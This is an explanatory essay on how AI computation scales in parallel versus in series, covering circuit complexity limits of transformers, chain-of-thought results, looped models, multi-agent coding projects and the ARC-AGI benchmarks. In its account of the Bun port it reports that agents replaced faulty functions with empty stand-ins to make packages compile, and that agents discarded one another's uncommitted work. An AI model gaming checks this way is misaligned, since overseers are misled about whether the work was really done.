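Engineers have kept more than 16,000 GPUs working on one model for weeks, and about 98,000 in a short test, so the claim that nobody knows how to make very many processors work together is wrong for this kind of work. As with AlexNet, they did this without a general method for parallel programming. A few standard operations such as the all-reduce handle most of the communication. According to *Gemini 2.5*, a single Python program coordinated all of Google's chips.

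None of this shows that training a network to predict the next token leads to general intelligence. Meta did find that more computing power brought predictable gains. It used small models, trained with at most 10²² operations, and its older Llama 2 models to forecast the largest Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low, which is impressive because the final run used almost 4,000 times as much computation as the largest of the small models. But it covered only one test, and a company can predict such scores accurately without knowing whether a model that keeps improving on them will ever reach general intelligence.

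## Reasoning models and the return of step-by-step computation

Meta could train Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs because most of the arithmetic in each step could run at the same time. A trained model still generates its answer one token at a time. Since 2024, developers have made more use of this serial process by building reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. They train these language models to write a long chain of thought, intermediate text that the model reads back before it answers. If some thinking can only happen one step after another, no program can speed it up by using more processors.

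### Swapping cups and running Rule 110

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone makes 1,024 swaps, each exchanging the cups in two places. One processor can follow the swaps in order, but many processors can finish sooner by combining the swaps in pairs. If the first swap exchanges places 1 and 2 and the second exchanges places 2 and 3, together they move the cup in place 1 to 3, the cup in 2 to 1 and the cup in 3 to 2. Another processor can combine the third and fourth swaps at the same time. The processors then combine these results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds, just as they would when adding 1,024 numbers in pairs.

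Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

```
left, own, right:  111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
next value:         0    1    1    0    1    1    1    0
```

Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

```
start   0 0 0 0 0 1
row 1   0 0 0 0 1 1
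row 2   0 0 0 1 1 1
row 3   0 0 1 1 0 1
row 4   0 1 1 1 1 1
row 5   1 1 0 0 0 1
```

Processors can work out all the cells of one row at once, but they need that row before they can start the next. Combining steps in pairs does not help much here, because the table for the combined rule grows rapidly, whereas any number of cup swaps combines into a list of five places. Two steps of Rule 110 depend on five cells, so the combined rule needs a table of 32 entries. Eight steps need 131,072 entries, and 1,024 steps need 2^2,049, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With a table of about two million entries, processors could jump ten rows at a time, but 1,024 rows would still take 103 rounds. Nobody knows a shortcut comparable to the one for the cups.

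### TC0, TC and P

Computer scientists describe this difference with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half of them are. A NOT gate reverses its input. Three classes of problem matter here:

- **TC0** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the input's length.
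- **TC** also allows the depth to grow, but only as fast as a power of the logarithm of the input's length. The logarithm (to base 2) of 1,024 is 10, and that of a million is about 20.
- **P** contains the problems that an ordinary serial computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of the input's length.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not. TC0 lies inside TC, and TC lies inside P. Most researchers believe that P contains problems outside TC, but nobody has proved it. The best candidates are the P-complete problems. If anyone found a fast parallel method for one of these, every problem in P would have one. The standard example of a P-complete problem is the circuit value problem, which is to compute the output of a given circuit on given inputs.

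| Task | Successive rounds in the best known method | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Remainder when a sum is divided by 7 | a fixed number | TC0 |
| Combined effect of *n* swaps of five cups | about log₂ *n* | TC, probably not TC0 |
| Row *n* of Rule 110 | nearly proportional to *n* | P, probably not TC |

Liu and colleagues classify Rule 110 as inherently serial because it can imitate any computer. They say that predicting a cell requires simulating every step. This is a little too strong, because a program can use a lookup table to skip some rows.

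### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in one pass. They assumed that the number of bits in each number inside the transformer grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. Such a number has relatively few possible values, so a circuit with three layers of gates can look up the result of an operation on it.

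The proof then goes through the transformer layer by layer. The circuit computes the attention scores for all pairs of tokens at the same time. Gates that count their inputs can add up many numbers in a fixed depth, so the circuit can also form the weighted averages quickly. It then looks up the layer's output for every token at once. If one of these additions takes depth *D*, a transformer with *d* layers needs a circuit of depth

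3 + (9 + 2*D*)*d*.

For Llama 3's 126 layers, the circuit depth of one pass is 1,137 + 252*D*, where *D* is the depth of the circuit used for summation. The depth is the same whether the text has ten tokens or a million, so one pass stays within TC0. If TC0 is smaller than P, no such transformer can, for example, solve every system of linear equations in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer would have similar limits, which they called the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, the property that lets developers train a transformer on thousands of GPUs also restricts what it can compute. They also suggested that the restriction might make learning easier, though they had no evidence for this.

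The theorem applies to perfect answers on sufficiently long inputs, and it does not give the length at which a particular model will fail. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 126 layers would be enough for 2^126 swaps. A real model that loses track of a hundred swaps has therefore probably failed to learn the shortcut rather than run out of layers. A model could more plausibly run out of layers when running Rule 110 for 10,000 rows. The theorem also does not cover models that read their own output.

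### Why writing things down helps

When a model writes a token and reads it back, the result of one pass becomes an input to the next. A model with 126 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs up to 126,000 layers in succession. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes *T* tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can.

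In their construction, each token records the output of one gate. Suppose a circuit reverses input A and then combines the result with input B in an AND gate. The model writes the reversed value of A as its first token. It then applies the AND to that token and B, and writes the result as its second token. The circuit can be any depth because each pass only has to compute one gate.

A very short chain adds little computational power. If the model can write only ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there are 1,024 possible chains, and a parallel machine can try them all at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly concludes that a chain adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but adds more if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

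Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on four tasks: adding numbers and taking the remainder, combining rearrangements of five objects, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating circuits. They trained some models to give only the answer and others to write out the partial results first. A chain of thought also gives the model more information during training, so to control for this they trained a third group to predict the same partial results without reading them back.

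Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored about 20% on the rearrangements, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only those that wrote out the partial results did well. With a chain of thought, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. Shallow models could do the additions at moderate lengths without a chain of thought, as expected for a problem in TC0.

These results fit the theory, but they don't show that the three tasks Li and colleagues call inherently serial really are. The rearrangements have the same ten-round shortcut as the cups. Repeated squaring also has a shortcut in this experiment, because the models had to give the remainder after division by a prime number. For example, squaring 3 ten times gives 3^1,024. Its remainder after division by 7 depends only on the remainder of the exponent after division by 6. That exponent remainder is 4, so 3^1,024 leaves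 the same remainder as 3⁴, which is also 4. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not quite meet the conditions under which cryptographers believe repeated squaring has no shortcut. The circuit task is the best evidence of the three, since it is P-complete in general.

Li and colleagues also wrote the chains themselves and trained the models to copy them, so the experiments do not show that a model can work out for itself what to write.

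### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that for many important problems, "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient" and progress needs more serial steps. They propose that running cellular automata, simulating many moving bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial. They classify the main designs as follows:

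| Design | Runs in parallel? | Can solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-layer network, one pass | yes | no |
| Transformer, one pass | yes | no |
| State-space model such as Mamba, one pass | yes | no |
| Recurrent network | no | yes |
| Model that repeats its layers | no | yes |
| Model with a chain of thought | no | yes |
| Diffusion model built on a TC0 network | not yet | no |

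State-space models resemble recurrent networks, but their steps can be regrouped, which is why they appear with the transformer.

The entry for diffusion models is new. These models start from random noise and refine it one step after another, but Liu and colleagues prove that any problem a diffusion model built on a TC0 network can solve with high probability is already in TC0, even if the model takes unlimited steps. They rely on an earlier result that the error shrinks in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *T* is the number of steps and *d* measures the complexity of the output. For an answer of fixed size, a fixed number of steps therefore gets close enough, however long the question is, and a fixed number of passes through a network of fixed depth has a fixed total depth. Published results fit this. For example, one diffusion model for text performed about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

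The theorem doesn't cover outputs that become more complex as the problem grows, or networks trained for a different objective. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that masked diffusion models, which fill in the blanks of a text over several passes, are equivalent to transformers that repeat their layers and have extra blank positions to work in. That proof is probably compatible with the theorem, because a model with room to write intermediate results has an output that can grow.

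Liu and colleagues also state limits to the hypothesis. A problem counts as inherently serial because of its worst cases, so a parallel method may still handle most of the cases that people meet. An approximate answer that is good enough to use may also be easy to find in parallel. The first limit affects their argument about mathematics. They point out that solving a school problem means working through a graph of dependent calculations, much like evaluating a circuit. But a school problem usually has only a few such steps, fewer than the dozens of layers in a transformer.

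Liu and colleagues' opening example, a hard Sudoku, is also awkward. The general version of Sudoku, on grids of any size, is NP-complete, so it probably lies outside P. They say themselves that the main difficulty with such problems is the amount of computation, and many processors can share the work of searching.

They have some experimental support from robotics. In simulations of a walking humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units did better than one with four layers of 4,096. They conclude that AI needs more processors, and also faster ones that move data with less delay. If so, the stall in clock speeds after 2005 still matters for AI, because the speed of each step limits how fast a chain of dependent steps can run.

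### One long chain or many short ones

Developers can use extra computation at answer time either by letting the model write one longer chain or by having it write several separate chains and choosing among the answers, often by majority vote. If each chain has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the chains' errors are independent, the majority of 15 chains will be right about 79% of the time. If each chain has only a 50% chance, voting does not help.

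In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built a task around this difference, in which a model gets a scrambled list of links between numbered points and has to find which of two targets a starting point is connected to. When the links form two separate paths, the researchers prove that a method which looks up fewer than about half the points on a path is right exactly half the time. In their tests, voting among chains that were too short was ineffective. The proof simplifies a chain of thought to a series of such lookups, and nobody has proved that real transformers are limited in this way.

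Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained small transformers on graphs with junctions, where a model could take a short route, a long route or a dead end. One model learned to write only the shortest path. It could not determine the right way at a junction, so it had to guess. With five sections, its chance of success would be 1 in 768, and it would need about 530 attempts for an even chance of at least one correct answer. Another model learned to search, including wrong turns and backtracking, and solved the task perfectly with a single chain. For the same total number of tokens, one longer chain from this model also did better than several chains that had been cut short.

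They then retrained a short-chain model on its own correct answers. On graphs with three sections, the share of valid solutions rose from 21% to 92% in four rounds. This partly resolves the doubt about Li and colleagues' hand-written chains, because the model learned to write longer chains than those in its original training data.

Long chains also did better in several tests closer to ordinary use:

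- On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports an advantage of 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points for serial refinement over voting, with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.
- *L1* (2025) finds voting "almost always worse" at the same number of tokens, although voting still improved some models' scores by more than 10%.
- In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model had to carry out a long series of simple operations. Voting helped slightly but came nowhere near the gain from a chain of thought.

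Other experiments favour parallel sampling. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three small reasoning models keep reasoning by replacing the end of their chain of thought with "Wait". On school mathematics, one model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its chains grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting among separate chains gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending one chain.

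This is good evidence against forcing a model to continue, but weaker evidence against long chains in general. A model that has finished a school problem has little left to do, and these models had not learned to use an instruction to wait. *ParaThinker* (2025) gives a fairer test, in which a single chain could run up to a set token limit. The average score over four benchmarks was 48.0% with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 47.2% with 128,000. The ParaThinker system, which writes several chains in parallel and combines them into one answer, did better than the alternatives at every token budget.

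The comparisons also depend on how computation is measured. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that the same number of tokens can require different amounts of arithmetic, because attention takes more work per token in a long text. A chain of 16,000 tokens needs about 128 million comparisons in each attention operation, while sixteen chains of 1,000 tokens need about 8 million in total, not counting the tokens in the question. The sixteen chains can also finish in roughly a sixteenth of the time, given enough chips. Most of the experiments that favour long chains count only tokens, which understates the computation those chains need.

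Much of the conflict disappears if a task needs some minimum number of serial steps. Chains with fewer steps mostly produce guesses, so voting among them helps little. Once chains are long enough, extra steps help less and less, and separate attempts can catch occasional mistakes. Mirtaheri and colleagues found signs of this with larger language models, which needed roughly a thousand tokens before voting was useful. But longer chains can also help because developers trained the model to write them, so these experiments alone cannot show that a task has no good parallel method.

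Parallel methods may improve too. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) reports that monitoring all the chains together gave higher accuracy than plain voting with the same number of tokens or fewer, while a rule applied to each chain separately did worse than plain voting.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, tested a model with 36 billion weights on hard problems from programming competitions. In each of 16 separate chains, the model wrote a program, then checked and revised it for up to 16 rounds. The system then submitted the program that passed the most checks. It used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem and beat GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, across 456 problems. Its single submission was correct as often as the underlying model got at least one of 16 ordinary attempts right.

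One reason for splitting up the work was the amount of computation that training required. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the chain's length. But once chains averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took around four hours on 256 GPUs. They attributed this mostly to the increasing computation that attention needs as chains grow. A Llama 3 step took about six seconds on far more chips. Llama 3 could learn from existing text, whereas a reasoning model in this kind of training must first write its own chains.

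### Models that repeat their layers

A model can also take more serial steps without writing more text. A looped transformer sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) defines a version that repeats only a middle block of layers and runs the first and last layers once. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the model repeats its whole stack of layers. A 24-layer model that ran its stack four times would go through 96 layers in succession while storing the weights of only 24.

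*LoopMTP* (2026) distinguishes looping a model's layers from feeding its internal state back as an extra position in the text. Feeding the state back resembles a chain of thought, but the model passes on a list of numbers, which can hold much more information than a word. Some looped models also learn when to stop, so they can use more steps on harder inputs. The variable number of steps matters for the theory because a transformer that always repeats its layers four times still has a fixed depth and stays within TC0.

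Early results are promising. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* cites experiments on arithmetic and reasoning in which a shallow looped transformer nearly matched an ordinary transformer with the same total depth. According to *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026), small models that repeatedly refine their answers have solved Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI visual puzzles, and developers have begun building larger looped models for general language.

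The parallelism tradeoff is also a practical problem for looped language models, because each repetition of their layers has to wait for the one before. *Solve the Loop* (2026) reports that these models tend to need substantially more computation to train than comparable ordinary ones. They can also run out of memory when they repeat their layers many times.

### How much of the software claim this supports

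The third premise of the software argument was that nobody knows how to make very many processors work together on general intelligence. If P is larger than TC, nobody will ever find a way to do this for some problems, at least in the worst cases. Amdahl's law then limits the gain from extra chips. But this limit applies to every possible program, so it does not mean that researchers are missing one that would remove it.

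People are subject to the same limit, since an hour of thought allows only about 360,000 successive neuron firings. If one layer of a transformer counts as one firing, a model with 126 layers performs as many steps in about 2,900 tokens. The comparison is crude, since a layer and a firing do different amounts of work, but Zhang and colleagues' model wrote chains more than twenty times as long. A shortage of serial steps is therefore unlikely to be what prevents current models from doing an hour of human mental work. A 160-hour month of work would take about 460,000 tokens, more than any single chain in these experiments.

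Some problems do need serial steps, and reasoning models now partly meet that need. The models still have to choose useful steps, which is closer to what Allen and Greaves meant by missing software. Ghosal and colleagues' model got more of the school problems wrong at 16,000 tokens than at 1,100, even though it had more than ten times as many serial steps.

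## Many AI agents working on one task, 2025–2026

Developers can also run several agents in parallel, each working step by step on a different part of the task. Libraries already handle the parallel arithmetic inside each agent. The new problem is how to divide a project among agents, which is more like managing a team than writing multithreaded code.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Carlini works for Anthropic, which develops Claude, but the compiler's code is public.

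No agent was in charge. Each one ran in an endless loop, and whenever it finished a session, the harness started a new one with an empty memory. A session went like this:

1. The agent chooses a task and claims it by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control program git makes the second one choose another.
2. It does the work in its own copy of the code.
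3. It fetches the other agents' changes, merges them with its own, uploads the result and deletes the text file.

The text file is a lock, like those used by threads, but the agents share much less than threads do because each agent's half-finished changes stay in its own copy, where no other agent can see them. Git reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines. Carlini says this happened often and Claude could resolve it. Git cannot detect when one agent's change breaks something that another agent's code relies on. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to stop agents from uploading such changes.

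The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, which cost just under $20,000. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard collections. The agents wrote 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for every line of the finished compiler, so most of their output must have been reasoning, commands and abandoned attempts.

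The compiler has serious limits. It relies on GCC, the standard free compiler, for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage came to over 60 KB and Linux allows only 32 KB. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed.

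Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, called the agents' compiler a "competent textbook implementation", according to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools. The agents had no internet access, but their training text almost certainly included a great deal about compilers. They were implementing a known design, which is easier than finding the kind of unknown program Allen and Greaves had in mind.

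Carlini does not report a run with a single agent, so it is unknown how much time the other 15 saved. The model clearly mattered, because the previous version, Claude Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large collections of tests but could not compile any large real project.

### When every agent met the same bug

Dividing the work was easy at first because the test collections contained hundreds of separate tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. Later, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program.

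Because the Linux kernel was one large job, all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. They got no further than one agent would have.

Carlini split the job again by using GCC as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and retest. If Claude's compiler gets one of 64 selected files wrong, an agent can find that file in six tests by halving the selection each time. Each agent starts with a different selection, so the agents find different bugs.

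The agents building Claude's compiler kept overwriting one another's work until Carlini noticed and changed the tests, which split the kernel into many small jobs. Some bugs appeared only when the compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those took a further technique. Carlini's method also depended on having another compiler that already worked, and the builders of a new kind of program would not have an equivalent.

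### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent splits a question among sub-agents that search for information at the same time. In Anthropic's own tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, according to *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary by the software company ZenML.

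The multi-agent system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens rather than from dividing the work among agents. A single agent with a larger token budget might have closed part of the gap.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two effects. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and total token budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In an independent team, the agents work alone and the system combines their answers without checking them. The changes below are relative to one agent's success rate,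 so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Centralized team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |

Teams whose agents debated did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%), but did 41.5% worse on planning. Overall, teams averaged 0.3% worse than single agents.

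Judging by the work logs, finance and planning seem to have come out so differently because the finance work was easier to divide among agents. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news, another can read the company's official filings and a third can study the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results until the end. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in place and crafts the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens they needed for thinking.

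Kim and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. That fits most of the table, but debating teams still gained a little on office tasks, where a single agent already succeeded on 62.9%. The differences on software repair and command-line tasks are the least reliable, because each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

The small token budget is a bigger reason for caution. It averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, or 1,200 for each of four agents, including any messages they sent. Carlini's agents wrote about 70,000 tokens per session. Equal budgets are the right way to test whether a team makes better use of a given amount of computation. They are much less useful for testing whether a well-funded developer can finish a larger project by adding agents, which is closer to Gustafson's case than to Amdahl's.

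Coordination still takes more work as teams grow. Going from five agents to ten roughly triples the total number of turns the agents take, according to a formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results. They fitted it mainly to data from small teams, so the prediction for ten is rough. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight. Total token use kept rising with team size, and tokens per agent don't measure how soon the application was ready or how good it was.

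### Training an orchestrator

In the systems so far, people decided how agents would work together. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model trained to decide this for itself. The model, called the orchestrator, can do a task alone or create sub-agents and give each a part. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed, because when all of them are trained together, it is hard to tell which one's work led to a good answer.

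Rewarding the orchestrator only for good answers did not work well, since it tended to do everything itself. Moonshot called this "serial collapse" and added a reward for creating sub-agents. That invites the opposite problem, "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator creates a crowd of sub-agents with nothing useful to do. A further reward for finished subtasks discourages it. The full reward is

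quality of the answer + λ₁ × reward for creating sub-agents + λ₂ × reward for finished subtasks.

During training, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero, so that in the end only the answer counts.

Moonshot also limited the number of "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent in each group. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to divide a task, three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and the orchestrator takes one more step to combine their results. The agents take 54 steps in total, but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 are critical. Dividing the same work evenly among the three sub-agents would reduce the critical steps to 20, but adding a fourth would not reduce them unless it took over part of the 30-step job. The number of critical steps is therefore the depth of the computation, measured in agent actions.

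In Moonshot's own tests, the swarm reached a given score on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its best score there was 79.0%, against 72.7% for the single agent. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, the swarm raised the score from 60.6% to 78.4%. But a single agent that cleared its history when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so most of that gain did not require a swarm. Splitting a task gives each sub-agent a short history to work from, and clearing a single agent's history has some of the same benefit.

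*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists Moonshot's claims of up to 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5 and 300 for its successor, K2.6. It adds that outsiders cannot fully reproduce the K2.5 work from what Moonshot has published, and that the K2.6 figure comes from product material. *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside test, shows that the number of agents is a poor guide to speed. K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

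### Porting Bun in 11 days

The largest of these projects translated Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes had caused many small memory leaks and occasional crashes. Rust rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May. He had expected the job to take a small team of engineers a year. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so this too is a developer's own report.

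Sumner ran about 50 workflows, scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents. At the busiest stages, 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and another fixed them. Sumner supervised by reading the output and changing the loops when something went wrong.

Several features of the job made it easy to divide:

- The old program specified what the new one should do. An agent could translate one of the 1,448 Zig files by following the original and a shared guide, without waiting for decisions from other agents.
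- The Rust compiler supplied a list of jobs. It found about 16,000 errors in the first translation, and the workflow sorted them by file and shared them out.
- Bun's tests, with about a million individual checks, are in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript. They could judge the Rust version exactly as they had judged the Zig one, and agents could work on different failing tests at the same time.

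People had decided years earlier what Bun should do and how its parts should fit together, which were the hardest questions. The Zig code was a single unit, though, and splitting it into about 100 packages that could compile separately still meant finding parts that depended on each other in a circle. Sumner had some agents plan where that code should go before others moved it.

The agents also interfered with each other's work. About two minutes after the full translation began, one agent set aside all uncommitted changes in the shared folder, another brought changes back, and a third deleted them. Threads that share memory have much the same problem. Sumner banned the commands responsible and spread the agents over four copies of the code. He could not give every agent its own copy, as Carlini had, because Bun's repository was too large for the disk to hold that many. Later, a single slow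 search held up every agent's reading and writing for minutes.

The agents took longer to get the program working than to write it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. (The article gives the number of errors as 1,600, which may be a confusion with the 1,610 changes that fixed them.) The agents spent most of the remaining time getting the program to start and to pass its tests on six combinations of operating system and processor.

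Some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and concluded that the new version of Bun was already in use on millions of devices.

### Human review and Amdahl's law

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is a case of Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one engineer 1,000 hours, 900 writing code and 100 reviewing it. If 16 agents share the writing and each works at the engineer's pace, the writing takes 56 hours and the whole project 156, a speed-up of 6.4 times. With 64 agents, the project takes 114 hours, a speed-up of 8.8 times. Making each of those 64 agents ten times faster only reduces the total to about 101 hours. No number of agents can make the project more than ten times as fast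 while one person does all the reviewing.

Taking on bigger projects does not help if a person has to read every line, because the reviewing grows in proportion to the writing. It helped in Gustafson's example because the serial part stayed at three minutes however large the job became.

The port added about a million lines to Bun. Someone reading 300 lines an hour would need about 3,300 hours to read them, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. At their peak the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and it would have taken 260 such readers to keep up. Even Carlini's much smaller compiler would take one person over eight working weeks to read, about four times as long as the agents took to write it.

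Reviewing can be done in parallel, since several people can read different files at once. Sumner gave most of the reviewing to agents, which saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that the program would free memory while another part was still using it, a bug that the compiler had accepted.

This removes most of the human reading, but a person still has to find out whether the agents are checking the right things. When Sumner asked for every package to compile, agents began replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the stand-ins stopped within a few hours. AI reviewers built on the same model as the agents writing the code may also miss the same mistakes, so Bun's best protection was probably the million checks that people had written beforehand.

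Carlini had to put most of his own effort into tests, because agents that work alone will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. He was also uneasy about programmers releasing software that no person has checked. A team building something new would have no old version to compare with and fewer tests to start from. It would spend more of its time deciding what the program should do and checking that it does it, so adding agents would speed up the project less than it did for Bun.

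## The ARC-AGI benchmarks, 2019–2026, and the abilities said to be missing

The agents that wrote a C compiler and translated Bun could check their work against an existing program or a large collection of tests. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, was more interested in tasks that neither a machine nor its developers have seen before. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that beating people at a known task is poor evidence of general intelligence. He also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI), which he hoped would be a better test.

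### Skill and intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two people start with the same knowledge and become equally skilled at a new game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

Developers can give a machine skill either by programming in what they know or by adding training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores millions of game situations with a good move for each, and treats any new situation like the nearest one it has stored. With enough entries, it could play any given video game well, but it would be useless at a different one. OpenAI's Dota 2 program trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it.

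He also used this argument against scaling, saying that more data improves a system on the situations the data cover but does not necessarily help with others. He accepted that later forms of deep learning might generalise better, but said their developers would have to demonstrate it on new tasks.

Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is disputed. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. A practical objection is that a system could learn medicine very inefficiently and still do a doctor's work. Chollet's measure matters most for work that nobody has done before, or that has left few records to train on.

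### One puzzle and three versions

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. A version cut down to single rows, with 2 for red, 1 for blue and 0 for an empty cell, would look like this:

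```
example 1:   2 0 0 0 1   becomes   0 0 0 2 1
example 2:   1 0 0 2 0   becomes   1 2 0 0 0
test:        0 2 0 0 1   becomes   ?
```

The first example fits both "move red three cells to the right" and "move red until it touches blue". The second example rules out the first of these rules, because red moves two cells to the left. The answer is therefore 0 0 0 2 1. Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns in ten colours, and the solver must get every cell right. The puzzles need no language or facts about the world, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

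ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, kept this format but combined several rules in one puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. The solver gives a shape the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes. In other puzzles, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to take the steps in order. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the first version and several minutes in the second.

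The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover the goal by playing. Chollet had suggested such an interactive format in 2019. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level is the ratio of human actions to machine actions, squared, so a machine that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. Later levels count more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

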